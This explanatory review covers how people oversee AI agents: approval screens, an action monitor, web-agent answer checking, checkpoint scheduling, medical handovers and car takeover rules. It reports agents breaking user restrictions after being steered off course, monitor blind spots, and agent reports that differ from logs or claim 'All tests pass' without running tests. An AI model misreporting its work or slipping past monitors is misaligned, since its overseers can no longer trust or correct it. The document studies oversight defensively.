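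Few workplaces receive as many harmful requests as harmless ones. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 payment requests, only 20 were harmful. At the rates in this study, a clerk with the short description would catch 9 of the 20 and wrongly refuse about 82 of the other 980. With the ledger, the clerk would catch about 15 and wrongly refuse about 139. Using the ledger would prevent six more harmful payments, but it would also lead to 57 more mistaken refusals and, if every decision took the median time, nearly five more hours of reviewing.

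Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that people stay just as alert when harmful requests are rare. The participants worked for about 20 minutes and every other request was harmful, so they had little chance to get used to approving. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger in real use and want future studies to vary the share of harmful requests.

### Dependencies across several steps

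The ledger is meant to save the reviewer from piecing together a history, so it should help most when the history is long. In 12-step workflows, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a connection, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

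The numbers offer only weak support for that explanation. Seven of 30 is 23%, close to the ledger's overall rate of 24%. Ledger users did no worse than usual on these cases, while log users did better than usual. With 30 decisions on each interface, this could easily be chance. A diagram may still be a good idea, but the study gives little reason to think that a sentence works especially badly for long connections.

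Participants approved about a quarter of all unsafe requests even when the screen showed the restriction at the top and a correct statement of the effect just above the buttons. Volunteers with nothing at stake may read less carefully than a clerk would. But these participants had the relevant facts and no time limit, so better information alone may not bring the rate of unsafe approvals close to zero.

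### When the monitor misses the violation

Participants in the study always saw correct statements. In actual use, the monitor has to find the violation first. Hossain and colleagues tested this separately, without reviewers. They gave the monitor 120 situations in which the next action would break the user's restriction. It raised an alert in 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" in six. In 120 matching harmless situations, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The 120 violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they amount to fewer than 120 independent tests.

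The monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Hossain and colleagues removed parts of the monitor to see what each contributed. It detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the links between files, and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. This supports their claim that the request itself contains little of the evidence. When they removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the monitor detected 30 and its false alerts tripled, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for checking actions against what the user prohibited.

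Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two agents on 120 tasks each in which something tried to steer the agent off course. Blocking both violations and unknown cases cut the number of runs with a prohibited effect from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. On 120 harmless tasks, blocking reduced the number completed from 104 to 100 for the first agent and from 110 to 106 for the second. Both agents ran on small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A more capable agent that works longer with more tools would give the monitor more to track.

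Automatic blocking prevented nearly nine in ten prohibited effects, while people with the ledger refused about three in four unsafe requests. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but it resembles Anthropic's result for obviously dangerous commands. If the monitor has already detected that an action breaks the restriction, asking a person mainly adds a chance that they will approve it by mistake. Hossain and colleagues accept this and would rather have people review the unknown cases, with the missing evidence listed on the screen.

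They have not tested that arrangement, and it could give the reviewer a lot of work. When they withheld part of the record from the monitor, it detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Companies whose tools keep patchy records would send their reviewers many unknown cases. A reviewer who cannot open the file or ask its owner has no more information about it than the monitor has.

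The seven missed violations are a different problem. Suppose the agent reads the raw rows through a tool that the monitor does not cover, and the monitor records only a harmless source. The screen would then wrongly list the totals sheet as the attachment's source, removing a justified doubt that a bare prompt would have left in place. The links on the screen lead to the same faulty record, so the reviewer would have to open the attachment to find the error.

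Hossain and colleagues recognise that a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias they want to prevent. They call for a study that shows reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, but have not run one. Skitka's flight experiment gives a reason for concern, since her students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though checking was easy. Links to evidence make checking easier, but Hossain and colleagues do not report how often participants opened them.

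### Shift handovers in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience with structured messages. At the end of a shift, one doctor passes patients to another, who must then make decisions without having witnessed the patients' history. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a handover program called I-PASS among trainee doctors at nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). The letters stand for what every handover must contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver.

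A contingency plan describes what the incoming doctor should do if something foreseeable happens, such as a fever returning overnight. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

Starmer and colleagues compared error rates before and after the program, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, while unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from having healthier patients in the second period. The spoken part of the handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

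The trial had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Besides a fixed list, the program included a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play for doctors, observation and feedback from senior doctors, and a publicity campaign. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the training.

A randomized trial in seven German intensive care wards came closer to testing a checklist alone. Doctors received a handover checklist on a tablet with brief instructions, and in the control periods they used an unrelated checklist on a tablet. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care, although patients had better organ failure scores in the first 24 hours. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers both this trial and the I-PASS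 research. A company that gives its reviewers a better approval screen and a short guide is doing something closer to the German trial than to I-PASS.

AHRQ rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderately certain. Almost all of the favourable clinical results come from the program's developers. Two randomized trials found no significant effect on patient outcomes, but they used measures such as length of stay, which a few prevented errors might not change.

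The developers later extended the program to 32 hospitals and included adult wards. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of observed handovers there with a very good or excellent restatement rose from 31% to 83%. Harm that doctors attributed to poor handovers fell by 47%. The doctors who reported the harm had also taken part in the program, which may have influenced their reports. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, though statisticians without ties to the company analysed the data.

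### From two doctors to a machine and a reviewer

The fixed list of contents carries over most easily. Software can fill in the same fields every time, without the training and reminders doctors need to cover every item. But a complete message can still be wrong. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three emergency physicians compared a language model's notes with doctors' notes for 50 patients. They found an error rate of 9.6% in the model's notes and 2.0% in the doctors'. The model rarely invented facts, but faulty logic and omissions were more common and potentially more harmful.

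That model was a version of Llama 2, which is now several generations old. More recently, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) found that notes drafted by a model and edited by doctors were more complete and correct than notes doctors wrote by hand. The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. But an approval prompt usually reaches the person who must decide without anyone editing it first. This is another reason to take its contents from recorded events and not from the agent's summary.

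The receiver's restatement carries over less well to agents. It works between doctors because the outgoing doctor knows the patient and wants the incoming doctor to understand. An agent that has gone off course might confirm a restatement that is wrong. Instead, software would have to compare the reviewer's answer with the monitor's record. For example, it could ask what kind of data is about to leave the company before it enables the approve button. A reviewer who had not read the screen would often get this wrong. Hossain and colleagues measured comprehension but did not make approval depend on it, so the effect of such a check on unsafe approvals is unknown.

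The extra question would also take time. Doctors spend two and a half minutes on each patient, about four and a half times as long as the median decision with the ledger. A reviewer with dozens of requests an hour might soon copy the answer from the screen without thinking, so a company would have to save the question for a few serious decisions.

I-PASS also addresses a different kind of failure, in which one well-meaning person forgets to pass on information or another misunderstands it. In the invoice case, the agent did something the user had prohibited. Even a perfect account of the remaining work would not reveal this unless someone compared the agent's actions with the restriction. The hospital trial therefore supports giving reviewers a fixed set of facts and checking that they understood them, but it is not evidence that reviewers will detect an agent's violation.

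Its training methods may be the more useful lesson, because training also helped in Skitka's follow-up experiment. Participants in the ledger study had two practice rounds, and nobody watched them work or told them afterwards which violations they had approved. A company could have an experienced colleague sit with a reviewer for an hour and discuss the decisions, as senior doctors did with trainees.

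## Reviewing a web agent's finished answer

An approval prompt concerns one action, but someone who sends an agent to search the web usually gets an answer at the end, such as a price or a list of recipes, and has to decide whether to act on it. That answer may be wrong even if the agent broke no rules.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name for studying how people work with such agents. The user types in a task, and an orchestrator replies with a plan, a list of plain-language steps that the user can edit. Once the user accepts the plan, the orchestrator gives the steps to agents that browse, run code or handle files. One half of the screen lists each step with the actions taken under it, and the software folds each completed step into a short summary. The other half shows the browser live and keeps screenshots, which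 the user can open from the matching action. The user can check the final answer by unfolding the steps or asking follow-up questions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check this agent's work in three studies of 12 participants each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. All six researchers had also worked on Magentic-UI, so they had little reason to make its display look bad.

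### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once, as people might with an agent working in the background. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Participants could step in or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

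In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed but still did not get the right answer. The other three had a plausible total, and they could not tell from the total alone that a ticket price had been estimated.

The failed pizza order had a different problem. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI shows the log and the browser side by side, so looking at the cart would have revealed the error.

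Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these counts don't measure how often web agents make errors in general. They are more useful for showing how people check. Many participants concentrated on the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

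### Three shorter versions of the trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries. The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design is a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots. The specification lists the requirements a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent has met. It then lists the assumptions the agent made, for example that a family buying a museum membership does not want to bring guests.

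In the second study, each participant used each design to judge three finished answers, two wrong and one right. The full trace was also always available.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 s |

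Participants caught the most errors with the specification, but each design had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to catch. The gap of six catches out of 23 could also be due to chance. Participants spent longest with the specification and went back to the full trace most often when using it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some complained that the specification was hard to connect with what the agent had done. It may have worked partly because people using it went back to the evidence.

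When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can carry out a sensible procedure badly. In the aquarium task, the agent has to look up the price of a day ticket for each family member, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price follows the same procedure as one that finds it, and flowcharts of the two would look almost identical.

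Comparing the agent's route with the one you would take can still reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error this way after noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child. But the comparison doesn't protect against a step that is present but wrong, and the flowchart, which emphasizes the route, had the lowest catch rate.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how plausible reasoning persuades people in a larger group. They divided 125 people among five conditions and asked each to judge eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics exam questions. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers chose participants who probably could not solve the questions themselves. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those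 who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 75% and 54%. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support a weaker claim, since seeing the reasoning did not lead participants to accept more wrong answers, but it did not help them reject more either. When participants called a trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and only 56% of those judgments were right.

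A fourth group saw arguments for and against each answer, and accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Only this group did better on both measures by more than a few points. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had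 a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary trace | With specification | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual results, so that seconds and confidence ratings can go on one scale. If M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation pooled over both conditions and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples, then:

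g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s

Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner on average with the specification. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds and the small-sample correction J was about 0.97, which gives a standardized effect of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure the practical value of saving 41 seconds.

The gain in accuracy is even smaller than it looks, because the average confidence ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They approved the other 11 both times, which would be called an unsafe approval rate of 46% if these were approval requests. The two extra correct judgments were both on right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

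With so few decisions, the study could have missed a real benefit. For the difference to stand out clearly from chance, participants would have had to catch about 20 of the 24 errors with the specification, instead of 13. The interval for time includes zero, so the specification may not have saved time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it comes from one of many comparisons in the study. The time and confidence figures also cover only decisions with a particular outcome (13 catches or 11 misses per interface), so they may partly reflect differences in people and tasks. The study does give a reason not to take speed or confidence as a sign that a new display works.

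The green ticks may explain the confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand from the agent's trace, and they ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly showed it as met. This is close to the experiment with misleading summaries that Hossain and colleagues called for in their work on approval screens, but nobody has analysed the decisions with wrong ticks separately.

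A larger study found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy in coding. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the six contained a silent defect, a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

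Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests. In 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example from the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases participants tested a specific risk, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times the participant looked at that evidence and did not recognise what it meant.

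One of the functions added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge would both give the right result, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would show a balance instead of zero. Many participants were therefore checking the work, but in ways that came close to approving it without review.

Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked, and the answers were more informative than their confidence ratings. The average thoroughness rating was 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The rating is useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating, since some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they did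 not, though part of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since everyone saw the results and there was no comparison group. Encountering an obvious fault seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive.

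### What a trace leaves out

A trace lists what the agent did, but some of the worst errors in the Magentic-UI studies were omissions. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetizer examples, although the heading of that section was visible. A trace has no entry for a page the agent never read, so a reviewer could check the whole trace, find no mistakes and still have an incomplete answer. In the third study, every participant complained on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they could check whether individual facts were right but not whether the search was complete.

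A finished answer can also hide a failed search. The agent searched for the youth price, didn't find it, and used an estimate in its calculation. This is the best argument for the yellow question mark. One participant in the second study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs suggested unjustified confidence.

Assumptions are harder to see because neither the user nor the agent may think of them as choices. The Seattle Aquarium has a separate price for Washington State residents, which its website shows only to visitors who tick a box. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside the state. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the layout of each website.

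Only two of the 12 participants in the first study noticed the assumption about the aquarium. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent rarely asked such questions because Mozannar and colleagues had instructed the orchestrator to interrupt the user as little as possible. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that, besides reviewing the finished work, they set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work.

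Listing the assumptions beside the answer lets a reviewer catch one without having watched the agent work. But in these studies a researcher wrote the list. In a product, a model would have to write it, and a model that hadn't identified residency as a choice would probably leave it out.

The agent's closing report contains even less than the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions of coding agents working for real developers. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. A low figure is to be expected, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log, but someone who reads only the report has not reviewed the work. Some claims were also unsupported, such as "All tests pass" in a session where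 the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then asked whether reports match what the agent did or what it had planned. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan and in the log. When agents kept to their plans, the reports matched the logs slightly better than the plans. The further agents strayed, the more the reports resembled the plans, even after allowing for the lengths of all three. The measure is crude because each report contains only about four claims, and it covers only coding. If web agents do the same, a reviewer who finds the reported process reasonable may be approving the plan again when the agent did something else.

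Some newer tools try to help reviewers check the source directly instead of relying on the agent's account. *HANSEL* (Zhang, 2026) shows the web pages behind an answer as live pages with the agent's filters still applied. A user who sees that the agent searched in the wrong place can change the location on the page and get the right results. In a study with 14 participants, this reduced the time and perceived effort of checking. Both can improve without anyone catching more errors, so the number of errors caught matters more. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested how quickly and accurately eight people could find information in traces, which is useful but does not help with what the traces omit.

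### When the right answer changes

Three participants noticed that the aquarium charges different prices on different days. One wanted to calculate the saving from the average price, another from the highest price, and the third from weekend prices only. Each method gives a different saving, and the instruction they all started from does not specify which is correct.

Other participants changed what they wanted as they went along. Some added dishes to the order after seeing the menu or asked for a different file format once they had the results. One wanted a comparison of several vendors after having trouble with the restaurant's own site. Another noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their marking to such changes and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant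 had asked for something else. Even with this lenient marking, ten of the twelve aquarium answers were wrong.

A checklist written before the task starts cannot include a requirement that the user thinks of only on seeing the result, and an automated check against the original instruction would pass an answer that the user no longer wants. Such late requirements are also a reason to keep a person at the handoff even if agents become much more accurate, because only the user knows, for example, that the family visits only at weekends.

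Changing the standard after seeing the answer can also hide a failure. A participant who decides that five recipes are enough may be sensibly judging what a dinner needs, or may just want to avoid running the task again. The study can't show which, and the participant might not know either. Someone who had written down beforehand what the answer must contain would at least notice that they had lowered their standard.

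The accuracy figures from the second and third studies don't reflect any of this, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues calculated them only on questions with a settled answer. They took the questions from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, whose official answers tended to follow the easiest path in ambiguous cases. For one question about shipping prices, the official answer is the price for a parcel that is not going to a private home, because home delivery requires ticking another box. An agent that skips the box is marked correct, even though a user who wants the parcel at home would get the wrong price.

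Participants wanted to change a requirement or an assumption in the list and have the agent redo the work that depended on it. Several also wanted to answer an approval prompt with an alternative instead of a yes or no. Three people in the third study disagreed with assumptions on the screen and would have changed them in their own work. The agent also has to act on the correction, so a display alone would not be enough. When the two participants who noticed the residency assumption asked for resident prices, Magentic-UI did not fulfil both requests.

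## Choosing when the machine should hand back control

In the aquarium task, the agent guessed a ticket price early on, and the user saw only the final total. A checkpoint, a planned stop where a person confirms the work so far, might have exposed the guess before other figures depended on it. But every checkpoint takes the user's time, even if the user finds nothing wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem, in which the best schedule gets the whole task right in the least expected user time.

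The researchers began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and filling an online shopping cart. Most people looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, read through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it repeated everything from that step. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

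### The expected time of a schedule

Suppose a task has N steps and the user has confirmed everything up to step i. If the next checkpoint comes after step j, the expected user time for the rest of the task is:

T(i, j) = cⱼ + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(i, m) × [D(i, m) + fₘ + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

The first term, cⱼ, is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j. P(i, j) is the probability that every step since the last checkpoint is right, the product of the steps' success rates. If they are all right, the expected time from step j onwards is V(j), given the best choice of later checkpoints. V(N) is zero because the task is finished at step N.

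The sum covers the cases in which something went wrong. Q(i, m) is the probability that the first mistake since the last checkpoint is at step m. D(i, m) is the time the user needs to find the mistake by inspecting the steps one by one, fₘ is the time to explain the correction, and R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j. The user then faces V(m − 1), because the repeated steps may also contain mistakes.

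A computer can solve this by starting at the last step and working backwards, finding the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point. The time it takes to explain a correction does not affect the result, because someone has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found.

### A task with two steps

The simplest nontrivial case is a task with two steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, and confirming, inspecting or repeating a step takes one unit of time. The user can check once at the end or after each step.

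Take p = 0.9. If the user has already confirmed step 1, the remaining time V₁ consists of one check and, with probability 0.1, one inspection, one repeat and another attempt:

V₁ = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V₁), so V₁ ≈ 1.33

With a single check at the end, a mistake in step 1 costs one inspection and two repeats, because step 2 built on it. A mistake in step 2 alone costs two inspections and one repeat:

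E = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + V₁), so E ≈ 1.88

With a check after each step, the user always pays for the first check, but a mistake in step 1 costs only one inspection and one repeat:

S = 1 + 0.9 × V₁ + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + S), so S ≈ 2.67

| Success rate per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |

At 90%, the extra check usually finds nothing and the user does better without it. At 50%, it prevents enough wasted work to pay for itself. For any p, the two totals are (7 − 5p − p²)/p and (6 − 4p)/p, which are equal when p² + p = 1, at a success rate of about 62%. (These figures assume that the user keeps to the same schedule after a mistake. Letting the user switch to the better one changes 2.67 to 2.59 and 8.50 to 8.25, so the order stays the same.)

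Longer tasks follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues simulated an image-editing task with 16 steps. Confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 seconds and repeating a step took 10 seconds. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the success rate was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there.

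They also compared their schedules with ones that placed checks at random. The random schedules did worst when they had very few checks or very many, and the best of them took only slightly longer than the optimized schedule. For tasks made up of similar steps, a company could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks, without calculating where to place each one.

### The study with 48 participants

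Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's intermediate checks. The agent made a mistake at the same point in both versions.

With intermediate checks, average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

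The average probably overstates what users would save in practice, because the agent made a mistake in every task that Zhou and colleagues compared. (Each participant also did one task without a mistake, so that they would not always expect one.) At the success rates assumed in the model (87.5% to 93% per step), the agent would complete about a third of tasks without a mistake, and intermediate checks would only add time to those. But a real agent can make several mistakes in one task, which would favour checking earlier.

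Most of the time saved was time spent waiting for the agent. Across both schedules, the agent's work took 78% of the time, confirming 13% and inspecting 9%. Intermediate checks increased total confirmation time and reduced inspection time by 17%, or about four seconds per task. Someone who does other work while the agent runs might therefore save very little, and would have to interrupt that work more often. Participants may not have waited through all of the agent's work. Seven tasks at the reported average of 247 seconds would take nearly half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

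Participants' preferences for when to check differed from the model's output. Several considered shopping trivial and wanted few checks, although the agent was least reliable per step on shopping tasks. They wanted more checks on important tasks such as planning a trip. Their view has some merit, because the model includes the likelihood of a mistake and the time needed to repair it, but not the damage it does.

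### Errors that the user misses

The model assumes that the user recognises every mistake at a checkpoint and that everything up to a confirmed step is right. Even in the first study, with eight people, users failed to identify a mistake in five of 40 trials. In two of these, it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, users of the cooking game saw that the result was wrong but could not find where the mistake began. Error rates were much higher in the earlier studies of approval screens and web agents.

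A missed mistake does more harm in this model than in ordinary review, because confirming a step removes it from later inspection. A user who overlooks a guessed price at the first checkpoint will start the next search after that point. In the model, the tenth check is also as reliable as the first, although fatigue from frequent prompts makes that unlikely.

Missed mistakes could also distort the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the software could estimate a step's success rate from experience as α / (α + β), where α counts successes and β counts failures. Benchmark results would supply the starting values. Suppose a step starts with nine successes and one failure, an estimate of 90%, and then fails three times in ten further runs. If the user notices all three failures, the estimate falls to 16/20, or 80%. If the user misses them and confirms all ten runs, it rises to 19/20, or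 95%, and the software schedules fewer checks when it should schedule more. Occasional audits by someone else would make the counts more accurate.

### A step that nobody can undo

The recursion measures a mistake by the time lost, on the assumption that the agent can repeat the work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for a deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person, and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

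In the two-step example, an irreversible step quickly changes the answer. Suppose step 1 looks up a supplier's account number and step 2 sends the money, each with a 90% success rate. If step 1 is wrong and nobody checks it before step 2, the company loses L, measured in the same units of time. Counting that loss, the expected time when checking only at the end rises from 1.88 to 1.88 + 0.11L. A check after step 1 prevents the loss, so the expected time with that check stays at 2.67, plus any losses from mistakes in step 2 itself, which are the same under both schedules.

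The middle check is therefore worthwhile once L exceeds about 7 units. If a unit is ten seconds, the break-even loss is the value of 71 seconds of the clerk's time, which is trivial next to an £18,400 payment. If the clerk notices only half of the wrong account numbers at the middle check, the threshold rises to about 16 units. If the clerk notices only 13.6%, the share that Anthropic's testers caught in the coding experiment, it rises to about 65 units, or 11 minutes. Even a poor check before an irreversible payment can be worth the clerk's time, though it will fail to prevent most of the losses.

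Neither schedule helps if step 1 is right and the agent sends the wrong amount in step 2, because both check step 2 only after the agent has sent the money. Preventing that mistake requires an approval prompt that shows the exact payment before the agent makes it. A company could place ordinary checkpoints according to error rates and repair times, and require a separate approval right before any irreversible step.

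The company also has to know which steps need human approval. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval. A spending limit would stop such a refund even if nobody had thought of refunds when planning the checkpoints.

### Taking over a moving car

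So far the agent has been able to wait at a checkpoint for as long as the user needs, but a car on a motorway cannot wait for a driver who may have been reading. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what must happen when such a car needs its driver to take over. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. In May 2026 the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, still named this regulation as the standard for such cars, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

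The handoff begins with a transition demand, a request for the driver to take back control. The car must show the demand visually and add a sound or a vibration. It must also suspend films, games and anything else the driver was doing on the car's own screens. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel. The system keeps driving throughout this period.

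If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally starts no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It stops wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once.

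For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before it gets there if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during the ten seconds allowed for the person to respond and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, or about 19 seconds if the car keeps its speed until it starts braking.

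The regulation also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver has not reacted after 15 seconds, it makes a transition demand. During the handoff, gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road. The driver can also take over by actively steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

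Looking at the road is a weak test, because a driver who has lost situation awareness can look straight ahead without knowing what the surrounding cars are doing. The ten seconds are the time before the car may begin to stop, and don't measure how long people need to drive competently again. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, warns against underestimating the demands on people who must supervise these systems.

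The statement responds to rules for vehicles that may have no driver who can take over. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). If nobody can take over, the vehicle's fallback has to be safe enough without human help.

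### When nobody answers an agent

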